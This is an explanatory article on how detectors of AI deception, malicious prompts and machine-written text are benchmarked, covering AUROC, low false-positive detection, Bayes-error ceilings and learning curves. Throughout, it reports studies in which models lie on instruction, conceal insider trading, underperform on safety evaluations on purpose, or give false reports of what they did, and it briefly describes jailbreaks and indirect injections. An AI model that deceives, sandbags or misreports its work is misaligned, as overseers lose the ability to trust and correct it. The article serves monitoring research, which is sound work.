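# Upper-bound performance claims in detector benchmarks and the statistical value of larger test sets

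## What a detector benchmark measures

In AI research, a detector is a system that scores how likely each example is to have a stated property. The example is usually something a language model received or wrote, and the property might be that a reply is a lie, that a prompt is an attack, or that a machine wrote the text. A detector benchmark is a set of examples with known labels, together with rules for turning a detector's scores into a few summary figures. Companies can use these figures to choose monitors for the systems they run. Researchers also use them to judge how well a whole method could perform at best. When they do, they tend to use the phrase "upper bound", and they often add that they used all the data they had. The value of either claim depends on what the figures measure.

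Each example in a lie-detector benchmark is a short conversation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. This last condition keeps honest mistakes from being labeled as lies.

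A malicious-prompt classifier checks the text going into a model. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) pools about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and indirect injections, which hide instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email.

Detectors of machine-written text score finished prose. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) began with 1,800 human texts from news, amateur fiction and the open web. Four language models then wrote new texts to match them and rewrote the human originals. Perrone and Romano ran five detectors on the results.

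### From scores to error rates

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector then flags every example that scores above it. The table lists ten invented replies (four lies and six honest answers), ordered by the score an imaginary lie detector gave them.

| Reply | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | lie |
| B | 0.90 | honest |
| C | 0.85 | lie |
| D | 0.80 | lie |
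| E | 0.70 | lie |
| F | 0.55 | honest |
| G | 0.40 | honest |
| H | 0.30 | honest |
| I | 0.20 | honest |
| J | 0.10 | honest |

With the threshold at 0.75, the detector flags A, B, C and D. The lies are the positives here, and it catches three of the four, so its true positive rate is 75%. It also flags one of the six honest replies, so its false positive rate is about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would catch the remaining lie without flagging any more honest replies, but lowering it below 0.55 would flag a second honest reply.

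Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest replies that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Here those are 75% and 83%, so balanced accuracy is 79%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this measure gives lies and honest replies equal weight whatever their proportions in the test. Ordinary accuracy depends on those proportions. A detector that never flags anything would get six of these ten replies right, an accuracy of 60%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

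All of these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC does not, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one lie and one honest reply. Reply A outscores all six honest replies, while C, D and E each outscore every honest reply except B, so the lie scores higher in 6 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 pairs. The AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on machine-written text, defines it equivalently as the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all possible thresholds.

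An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. A detector can also score below 0.5. BERT-Defense, one of the detectors Perrone and Romano tested, scored 0.210 on text straight from a language model, which means it usually rated human text as more machine-like than the model's text.

AUROC and balanced accuracy both require malicious and harmless examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* has 17 datasets after a merger, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. These eleven therefore have no AUROC of their own, and each can be used to calculate only a true positive rate or only a false positive rate.

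### High AUROC, few detections

Suppose an operator can tolerate no false alarms on the ten replies above. The threshold must be above 0.90 to avoid flagging reply B, so the detector catches only reply A. It misses three of the four lies, even though its AUROC is still 0.875.

Ten examples are too few to measure a 1% false positive rate, the level many papers report, so this example uses a larger, invented set of 1,000 honest replies and 100 lies. Twenty lies get the highest scores. Next come 20 honest replies that look suspicious, then the other 80 lies, then the remaining 980 honest replies. The detector misranks only the pairs made up of one of the 20 suspicious honest replies and one of the 80 lies below them. There are 1,600 such pairs out of 100,000, so the AUROC is 0.984. But a 1% false positive rate allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold cannot drop below all 20 suspicious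 replies, and the detector catches 20% of the lies. At a 2% false positive rate, it catches all of them.

Real detectors can behave much like this. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, studied AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated apps and then report to the user. They trained probes to recognise reports that made false claims about what the agent had done. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. On 37 runs with such claims and 295 without, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught seven of the 37 false reports (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. Even the 1% result is somewhat generous, because Zhang and colleagues set the false positive rate per turn but counted detections per run. Runs averaged 16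 turns, so more than 1% of honest runs would probably set off at least one alarm.

The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On text straight from a language model, Perrone and Romano found that FastDetectGPT had a slightly higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983) but detected slightly less of the text at a 1% false positive rate (91.2% against 93.5%). On human text that a model had rewritten, FastDetectGPT's AUROC fell only to 0.874, but the share it detected fell to 30.8%. Perrone and Romano treat the detection rate at 1% as their main result because a false accusation of using AI can do real harm to a writer. Low false positive rates also matter when monitoring a busy system, where a 1% rate on a million honest replies a day means 10,000 false alarms.

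### What the data are for

Researchers use three separate sets of data to build and test a detector. They fit the detector on training data, use validation data to choose between versions and often to set the threshold, and compute the figure they publish on test data. They keep the sets separate because a detector can fit the quirks of its training examples, and because the version that scores best on the validation data tends to owe some of its score to luck.

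Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a simple form of this arrangement in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained lie-detecting probes on small sets of about 200 factual statements and tested them on ten much richer collections of honest and deceptive replies. To choose the probe with the best average performance, they set aside 50 replies, half of them deceptive, from each of three of those collections and excluded them from testing. Cooney and colleagues went further by tuning their detectors on 3,000 examples that shared neither trivia questions nor lie-inducing instructions with the roughly 5,000 test examples.

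*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, sets the detector's threshold on one dataset of 263 attacks and 399 harmless prompts, then tests the detector on other datasets without changing it. One of these consists of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, so it tests only for false alarms.

### Sample and population

The replies in a test set matter because they represent a larger population, such as all the lies of a certain type that a certain model might tell. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit for language model tests in general by treating a test's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing such tests, calls the result a noisy estimate of a quantity in the population.

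The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the two quantities separate names in *New Report*, a summary from February 2026. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because it has to account for the choice of questions. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same holds for detectors, and most claims about what a detector can do are about the population.

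The standard error of a score is how far the measured value typically falls from the true one because the examples were chosen by chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured score, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the 30.8% above, Perrone and Romano give an interval from 26.4% to 34.7%. That is fairly wide for a test with 7,200 rewritten texts, probably in part because they set the threshold separately for each source of text. Each source has 600 human texts, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the six highest-scoring ones.

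Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a stated size when the difference exists. If one lie detector catches 90% of lies in the long run and another catches 80%, and each is tested on a separate set of ten independently drawn lies, the weaker detector will do as well as the stronger one, or better, about 38% of the time. Ten lies per detector therefore give the test too little power to tell them apart reliably.

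None of these terms covers the case where the benchmark samples the wrong population, as when a detector is used on kinds of lies that the benchmark didn't include.

### Probes for deception in Llama 3.3

A much-cited result in lie detection combines most of these elements. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They compared two very simple training sets.

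One training set consists of factual statements, each of which appears twice as the model's reply, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest. The probe is trained to identify from the activations which instruction was in force. Training leaves out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement. Natarajan and colleagues explain that this cuts the statement off before it becomes true or false, so the probe has to rely on the model's intent instead of the content. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the other training set as short role-play stories, in which the model plays a character who stands to gain from honesty in some stories and from deceiving another person in others.

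The tests were much more realistic than the training data. In some, Llama concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The probe distinguished deceptive replies from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test datasets. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that gave 1% false positives on ordinary chat unrelated to deception.

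The two results use different negatives. The AUROC compares lies with honest replies from the test scenarios, whereas the 1% false positive rate is for everyday chat. The probe fired far less on chat than on those honest replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this as a sign that it may respond partly to text about deception, not only to deception itself. For example, it sometimes fired when the model was honestly confessing to an earlier deception. A 1% false positive rate on chat therefore doesn't guarantee the same rate on honest replies in situations that encourage lying.

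Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment and found that the released code did not set the threshold the way the paper described. The code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the chat replies, when it should have averaged the scores within each reply first. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. An error of this kind does not affect AUROC, which does not depend on a chosen threshold.

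Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought probes were promising for future monitoring, but even with their original figures, they judged current performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well just by reading the transcripts and judging whether Llama had been deceptive, although they had put more work into refining the probe than into this comparison.

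Someone deciding whether to rely on such probes would also want to know how good a detector of this kind could get and how certain the existing figures are. These probes were trained on short facts and simple stories, and training on data closer to the tests might have produced better ones. Every figure comes from a limited set of replies, and one fell by 23 points after a change to the threshold.

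## Four meanings of "upper bound" in a detector benchmark

Researchers who report an upper bound or ceiling for a detector can mean any of four figures.

| Figure | What it is | Can a detector beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap limit | The best score any detector could reach from the inputs it sees | No |
| In-distribution reference | The score of a detector trained on labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on | Yes |
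| Post-hoc best | The highest test score among many detectors | Yes, although luck can also push the figure above the overlap limit |
| Upper confidence limit | The top of the range of uncertainty around one detector's score | Yes |

Only the overlap limit restricts what future detectors can do. It is also the hardest to find, because a test score alone can't reveal it.

### How overlap limits every detector

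Suppose that human and machine texts are equally common, and that a detector can see only which of three kinds a text belongs to.

| Kind of text | Share of machine texts | Share of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 0% | 50% |

Kind A always comes from a machine and kind C always from a human, so a good detector gets both right. It can only guess on kind B. Half of all texts are kind B and half of the guesses are wrong, so the detector misjudges 25% of texts. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because kind B texts look the same whether a human or a machine wrote them. Statisticians call this lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error.

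Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two columns are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them in each row, which here is (50% + 0% + 50%) / 2, or 0.5. A TV of 0 means that both sources produce any given text equally often, and a TV of 1 means that they never produce the same text.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains how the two quantities are related. For each possible text, the best detector picks the source more likely to have produced it, so it is wrong whenever the text came from the less likely source. Adding up these errors gives a Bayes error of ½ × (1 − TV) when the two sources are equally common. In the example this is ½ × 0.5, or 25% again. More training data or a better algorithm can bring a detector closer to this limit, but Schnell stresses that the overlap is a property of the data, not the classifier.

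Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a matching limit for AUROC. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. The share of machine texts in that set (the true positive rate) can exceed the share of human texts in it (the false positive rate) by at most TV, because TV is the largest such difference for any set. The true positive rate also can't exceed 1. On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, the highest curve these rules allow starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. AUROC is the area under the curve. The only area missing is a triangle in the top left corner, with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

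AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

For a TV of 0.5, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The three-kind example reaches this limit. A detector that ranks A above B above C correctly orders every pair of machine and human texts except the quarter in which both are of kind B. Counting each of these ties as half right gives 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

Other data with the same TV can have a lower best possible AUROC. Suppose there are only two kinds of text. One makes up 75% of machine texts and 25% of human texts, and the other makes up the rest. TV is still 0.5 and the Bayes error is still 25%, but the best possible AUROC is only 0.75. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that a detector can reach their bound for machine-text distributions they constructed for the proof, which are much like the three-kind example. For real text, the formula gives an upper limit that even the best detector may not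 reach.

The same argument limits detection at low false positive rates. With a TV of 0.5 and a 1% false positive rate, no detector can catch more than 51% of machine texts. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

### The dispute over machine-written text

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV will shrink if language models keep getting better at imitating people. By their formula, even the best detector has an AUROC under 0.7 when TV is below 0.2. There are too many possible texts to measure TV directly for real prose, so they sorted the tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the resulting sequences for web text and for the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. TV was smaller for larger models. This evidence is limited because merging tokens can hide differences between the two sources, though it can't create them, and a trend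 within one family of old models may not hold for later ones.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepted the formula but objected to judging one text at a time. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read many of its posts. If all the posts come from the same source, each one adds evidence, and the TV between collections approaches 1 as the number of posts grows. In the three-kind example, a detector with two texts from one source has to guess only when both are of kind B. That happens 25% of the time, so TV rises to 0.75 and the AUROC limit to about 0.97.

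Real sources may be much closer together. For a TV of 0.1, the AUROC limit for a single text is about 0.6. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples the number. They assumed that the best detector achieves the AUROC given by the formula. The two-kind example shows that it doesn't always, but their main point doesn't depend on that assumption.

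They also tested the idea on real text. The AUROC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else, such as retraining the classifier on pairs, presumably contributed.

In an updated version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues replied that independent texts are often unavailable, since sentences in one document are related and a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues had already extended their theorem to related texts, but the more closely related the texts are, the more of them a detector needs. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, and this seems right. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the sources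 become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much a detector can learn from whatever difference remains. A collection of posts is a different input from a single post, so it has a different limit.

Critics also pointed out that language models choose their words with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. This restricts a model to a limited set of texts, and a person would almost never write one of them. The true TV is then close to 1, and the formula rules out almost nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no practical detector could exploit this without knowing the seed. They redefined TV to count only differences that an efficient algorithm can find, and showed that their bound still holds apart from a negligible term. The limit for detectors with unlimited computing power can therefore be much higher than the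 limit for detectors that anyone could run.

Both groups assumed that human writing has a single known distribution. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that this is wrong for universities, where each student writes differently and the assessor usually doesn't know how. Suppose that for 10% of students, the TV between their writing and machine text is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine texts must flag at least 75% of these students' honest work, which is 7.5% of all honest work. If the university instead limits the false positive rate to 1% for every student, and the smallest TV for any student is 0.05, no detector can catch more than 6% of machine texts. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. They show that the upper bound on a detector's performance can be much lower when it has to be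 fair to every student than when only its average performance counts.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

If a detector scores 0.90 on data that was not used to build or choose it, then, apart from sampling error, the best possible detector would score at least 0.90 on data of that kind. The score is therefore a lower bound on the best possible performance. Calling it an upper bound requires a further reason, because the score does not show how much better a detector could do.

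In Garland's formula, TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1, where accuracy is measured for a classifier on equal numbers of positives and negatives. An accuracy of 90% therefore means a TV of at least 0.8, while 50% means only that TV is at least 0, which is always true. Garland notes that a classifier's failure may suggest that two sources are hard to tell apart but can't prove it, because the classifier may be poor.

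The AUROC bound also gives a minimum TV for a measured AUROC. FastDetectGPT's AUROC of 0.874 on human text that a model had rewritten implies a TV of at least about 0.5. The true TV could be close to 1, in which case a much better detector is possible.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* applies the same reasoning to auditors who build detectors with limited resources. It describes the best score among the detector designs tried as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with those resources, since other designs might do better. But the paper's contour plots show the best test-set score from 64 training runs, which may be partly luck and so is not a safe lower bound. The line plots avoid this problem by showing the mean of the 64 runs.

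Knowing how the data were generated is one way to justify an upper bound. In another experiment in the same paper, a dishonest developer answers an auditor's query with a classifier's response to a different input, chosen so that the yes-or-no answer is always wrong. Detectors given only the query and the answer had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or the amount of training data. The score alone could reflect poor detectors, but together with the experiment's design it makes a real limit plausible. The researchers trained each of the 1,500 classifiers on its own randomly generated data, so without information about the particular classifier, a yes or no gives a detector little basis for judging whether the answer is genuine.

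### Estimating the Bayes error from soft labels

For most real data, nobody knows the two distributions. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the Bayes error without building a detector. It uses soft labels, which give the probability that each example is positive instead of a yes or no. If a text is 90% likely to be machine-written, the best guess is wrong 10% of the time. Averaging these unavoidable errors gives an estimate of the Bayes error. For four texts with soft labels of 0.9, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2, the errors are 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.2, so the estimate is 17.5%. With 10,000 correct soft labels, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes error.

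But correct soft labels are rarely available. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies the effect of using substitutes. One substitute is the share of several people who say yes to each example. This makes the estimated Bayes error too low on average, and the ceiling too high. With one vote per example, every label is 0 or 1 and the estimated error is always zero.

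Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks quickly with more votes on clear examples, but slowly on ambiguous ones. They applied the result to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, split into animals and everything else. With about 50 votes for each of 10,000 photos, the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with a bound of 56 points from earlier theory. But 0.28 points is more than five times a strong image classifier's 0.05% error rate on the same photos, so the new bound is too loose to show whether that classifier has reached the limit.

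The votes may also reflect a different task from the original labels. The people who voted on the CIFAR-10 photos saw shrunken versions, while the original labels came largely from searches for the full-size images. The voters were less certain as a result, and the estimated Bayes error was higher than the image classifier's actual error rate. The true Bayes error can't be higher than any classifier's true error rate, so the estimate had to be wrong.

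Ushio and colleagues correct such labels by calibration, using one ordinary yes-or-no label per example. With calibrated labels, for instance, 70% of the examples with a soft label of 0.7 are positive. But calibrated labels can still give the wrong Bayes error. If half the examples are positive and a perfect detector exists, giving every example a soft label of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but implies a Bayes error of 50%, when the true figure is zero. They therefore recommend isotonic calibration, which adjusts the values of the labels without reversing their order. They proved that the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the data grow, provided the original soft labels correctly rank the examples by how likely they are to be positive.

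That condition is hard to meet in detector benchmarks. The correct soft label for an essay is the share of all essays with exactly the same words that are machine-written. Teachers' suspicions may rank essays differently, since a stiff style may look suspicious without being more common in machine text. If their ranking misses real differences, the method will tend to overestimate the Bayes error and so underestimate the ceiling.

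### Scores that stand in for a ceiling

Most detector papers use one of the other three figures instead of estimating the Bayes error. For an in-distribution reference, Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each test dataset and tested them on the remaining 20%. They described the result, an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, as the best achievable when training and test data match.

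This is partly justified. With unlimited training data and a training procedure that maximised AUROC directly, such a probe would do at least as well as any other linear probe on the same activations, whatever data the other probe was trained on. The reference therefore approximates the best performance of one type of detector on one kind of data. With few training examples it may fall well short of that, which is one argument for using all the data available. Other types of detector may also do better.

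Natarajan and colleagues used "ceiling" for a different quantity, the average of the best scores chosen post hoc from a set of probes trained on simple facts. For each dataset, they picked the probe with the highest test score. The average was 0.797, far below the in-distribution references. At most, it describes how well someone could do by choosing perfectly from that set of probes.

A post-hoc best, the highest score among the detectors tested, may be inaccurate as an upper bound because the highest of many scores is often partly luck. Suppose the true ceiling is 50% accuracy and ten detectors guess independently at random. If each is tested on 20 examples, there is about a 45% chance that at least one gets 70% or more right. A post-hoc best can therefore be higher than anything achievable on new data, though it can also be below the true ceiling if none of the tested detectors is good.

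The upper end of a confidence interval applies only to the detector that was tested. Perrone and Romano's interval for the share of rewritten texts that FastDetectGPT caught ended at 34.7%, so this detector's true rate on such texts is unlikely to be much higher. Another detector could still catch 90% of them. For false positive rates, operators often need the upper end most, because a detector with no false alarms in a small test could still produce some in use.

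Adding training examples usually raises an in-distribution reference, while adding test examples usually lowers the upper end of an interval towards the measured score. When a paper reports an upper bound found using all its data, readers need to know which kind of upper bound it is.

### Hard cases

AI Liar, one of Natarajan and colleagues' datasets, has only 54 examples, so an 80/20 split leaves about 43 for training and 11 for testing. Suppose a zero-shot judge, a language model that has seen no labelled examples, reads the 11 test transcripts and identifies the lies better than the in-distribution reference does. This could happen because a probe on a large model's activations has thousands of weights to fit, and 43 examples are not many for that. The judge can also use what it learned in its own training. If its advantage is real, the overlap limit for the transcripts is at least as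 high as its score, and the reference was too low to serve as a ceiling for all detectors.

The advantage might not be real, though. Eleven examples contain at most 30 pairs of one lie and one honest reply, so reversing the ranking of a single pair changes the AUROC by at least 0.03.

*Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026), a study of deception in text, found a similar pattern. On a dataset of 121 samples, GPT-4o with only four labelled examples in its prompt did as well as or better than models fine-tuned for the task. The fine-tuned models did better on the other six datasets. An in-distribution reference is least convincing as an upper bound when its training set is small.

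Extra inputs can also make a detector seem to exceed its upper bound. In the lie-detection experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, detectors without access to the model's hidden layers reached an average AUROC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. With activations from one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 after only 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000. The overlap limit for text doesn't apply to a detector that also receives activations. The score of 0.90 was probably well below that limit anyway, because the detectors received the text only as compressed word counts.

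The researchers showed the detectors the question and the reply, but not the instruction telling the model to lie or be truthful. The activations helped partly because they can carry traces of that instruction. Someone with the full conversation and a copy of the model could calculate the activations, so they would give that person no new information, although they might make the existing information much easier for a small probe to use.

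A ceiling can be accurate and still mislead if the dataset is unusually easy. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but that their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. The 0.998 figure applied only to clean text. The collapsed scores weren't a ceiling for restyled text either, because adding a variety of styles to the training data raised the same kind of probe's average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles the probes had not seen.

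## Why ceilings are estimated with all the available data

A detector trained on too few examples can score well below what that type of detector could achieve, so researchers who want to estimate a ceiling usually train on as much data as they can. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, used such a ceiling to explain some poor results from probes trained on conversations written by language models and tested on separate datasets. Probes meant to recognise whether a reply follows the user's instruction reached a mean AUROC of only 0.71 after training on 590 conversations written from a general description of the task. An in-distribution reference, the same kind of probe trained on examples from the test datasets, reached 0.98. Probes could therefore do the task, and the low score was due to the training data.

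If the second score had also been low, it would have suggested that probes of this kind won't work well in practice. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. More training data from the target distribution (the kind of data the detector will face in use) improves a detector on average.
2. With all the available data, the detector is near its plateau, where more data would add almost nothing.
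3. The test conditions are at least as favourable to the detector as the conditions of use.

If all three are true, the detector will do no better in use than in the test, apart from chance error in the test score. Suppose a research team trains a probe on 4,000 of its 5,000 labelled replies and measures an AUROC of 0.75 on the rest. A company with only 300 labelled replies from its own users, whose conversations are messier than the team's, should expect an AUROC of at most 0.75 from such a probe.

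### When more data makes a detector worse

More training data usually helps, but there are exceptions. A learning curve shows how a classifier's performance changes with the number of training examples. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected such curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error rate rose at some point as the data grew, or that the gains did not shrink steadily. On some curves the error peaks and then falls, while on others it rises and has not recovered by the largest size tested.

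How often curves are ill-behaved depends heavily on the learning method. Linear discriminant analysis, an old way of fitting a linear classifier, produced ill-behaved curves 37.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for logistic regression, which many probes use. The statistical test could wrongly flag up to 5% of curves, so logistic regression may hardly have the problem.

However, these datasets were ordinary tables, and probes often have far more input features than such tables do. Yan and colleagues found that the error of linear discriminant analysis peaks when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of features. One of the linear probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, by Wu and Wei (2026), had 3,584 features. A researcher who fitted a probe of that size by linear discriminant analysis on about 3,500 examples might get a higher ceiling by discarding half of them.

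Extra data can also hurt if they don't come from the target distribution. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on one to ten real spam emails, then added more written by GPT-4o mini. Doubling the number of spam emails with synthetic ones raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.026 on average, roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones. With ten or twenty times as many, performance fell again, apparently because the probes began to fit the model's writing style. "All the available data" therefore shouldn't include everything a language model could generate.

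### Extrapolating to the plateau

Researchers can check whether a detector is near its plateau by training it on subsets of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. A common choice is

error(n) = limit + a·n^(−b),

where n is the number of training examples and the error can be 1 − AUROC. The limit is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The second term is the part that more data can remove: a sets its size, and b sets how quickly it shrinks.

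Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 with 250 training examples, 0.93 with 1,000 and 0.945 with 4,000. The first fourfold increase in data adds 0.03 and the second adds 0.015. If each further fourfold increase also adds half as much as the last, the remaining gains are 0.0075, 0.00375 and so on, which sum to 0.015. The extrapolated ceiling is 0.945 + 0.015 = 0.96. In the formula, the limit is 0.04, b is 0.5 and a is about 0.95. The detector would need about 36,000 training examples to come within 0.005 of the ceiling.

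This estimate is very fragile. The formula has three unknowns, so it can fit the three points exactly, which leaves no data to test whether the formula is right. Small changes in the scores also change the estimate a lot. The table shows the effect of changing one score at a time by 0.005.

| AUROC at 250 | AUROC at 1,000 | AUROC at 4,000 | Extrapolated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.945 | 0.96 |
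| 0.90 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.945 | 1.025 (impossible) |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.940 | 0.945 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.950 | 0.99 |

Errors this large are normal. Checkervarty trained each probe on eight random samples of each size and averaged the results, and the gain from one size to the next still had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01.

Extrapolation can work well over a limited range. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the researchers who probably first fitted this formula to observed data used it to predict how neural networks would perform with 60,000 examples, and they were almost exactly right. Predicting the limit is harder because it lies beyond any amount of data anyone could use to check it.

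To study plateaus, Wu and Wei built six safety datasets with up to a million labels each, because on many public datasets probes were either nearly perfect after 32 labels or still improving when the labels ran out. They trained probes on 20 language models. In one test, they predicted whether collecting more labels or switching to a larger language model would reach a target error more cheaply. Fitting a power law with a limit to the current model's learning curve gave the right answer in 40% of 45 cases. A formula fitted to several smaller models at once was right in 73%.

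In one study, the amount of data needed varied widely between models. When telling true statements from false ones, a probe on a 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its plateau, while a probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200. By the study's formula, 5,000 labels would take the first probe about 95% of the way and the second only 38%. The same dataset could therefore give a good estimate of the ceiling for one model and a poor one for another.

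The amount of data a probe needs also depends on the task. Checkervarty counted a probe as having levelled off once no further doubling of the data added more than 0.01 to its AUROC. Probes for high-stakes situations levelled off with 110 to 170 synthetic conversations, while some probes for instruction-following were still improving at 590. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained lie-detecting probes on far more data and tested them on AI agents carrying out hidden side tasks. Increasing the training set from 39,000 to about 153,000 examples raised the AUROC for all 12 combinations of four probe types and three large models, although three of the gains could have been due to chance. Eleven of the gains were at most 0.026, and the other was 0.175.

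If a curve is still rising when the data run out, the last score is only a lower bound on the plateau. The curve for one of Checkervarty's three ceilings was still rising, so the paper gives that ceiling as "at least 0.984".

### Tests that are harder than real use

Detectors are often tested under easier conditions than they face in use. The training and test examples come from the same source, and nobody is trying to fool the detector. Lies told on instruction also seem easier to detect than lies a model has learned in training. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors that use a model's activations or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to deny a hidden behaviour.

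But a test can also be harder than real use, and then a low score isn't an upper bound on how well the detector could do. One reason is that the test may not contain what the detector is meant to detect. A model trained to say something false may come to believe it or may repeat it by reflex. In either case there is no lie, so a detector that correctly reports none loses points. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

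Another reason is that researchers often test detectors on weaker models than the ones companies want to monitor. On instructed lies, all four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested tended to do better on more capable models. Wu and Wei found the same pattern with a million labels per model. On the true-or-false task, 1 − AUROC fell from 0.18 for the smallest model in one family to 0.056 for the largest. Performance plateaued at a higher level on the largest model, so a ceiling measured on the smallest would have been far too low for it.

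A detector's operator may also have options that the test left out. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes read the model's activations after the model is asked a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything the user did not ask for. On the smallest model they studied, rewording this question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33.

### Training and testing on the same stock of data

Using all the data for training leaves nothing to test on. With 1,000 labelled examples, a researcher might train on 800 and test on 200, but the detector then has less training data and its score is based on only 200 examples.

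K-fold cross-validation is a way around this. With five folds, the researcher divides the examples into five groups of 200, trains a detector on four groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The score then uses all 1,000 examples, although each detector trains on only 800. On the invented learning curve above, that would lower the AUROC by about 0.004. With ten folds, each detector would train on 900 examples and the loss would be about 0.002.

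Five-fold cross-validation makes the score's uncertainty hard to estimate. Any two of the five training sets share 600 examples, so an unusual example can affect four of the five detectors. The usual standard error treats the 1,000 test results as independent, which they aren't. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of the score's variance is unbiased for every kind of data.

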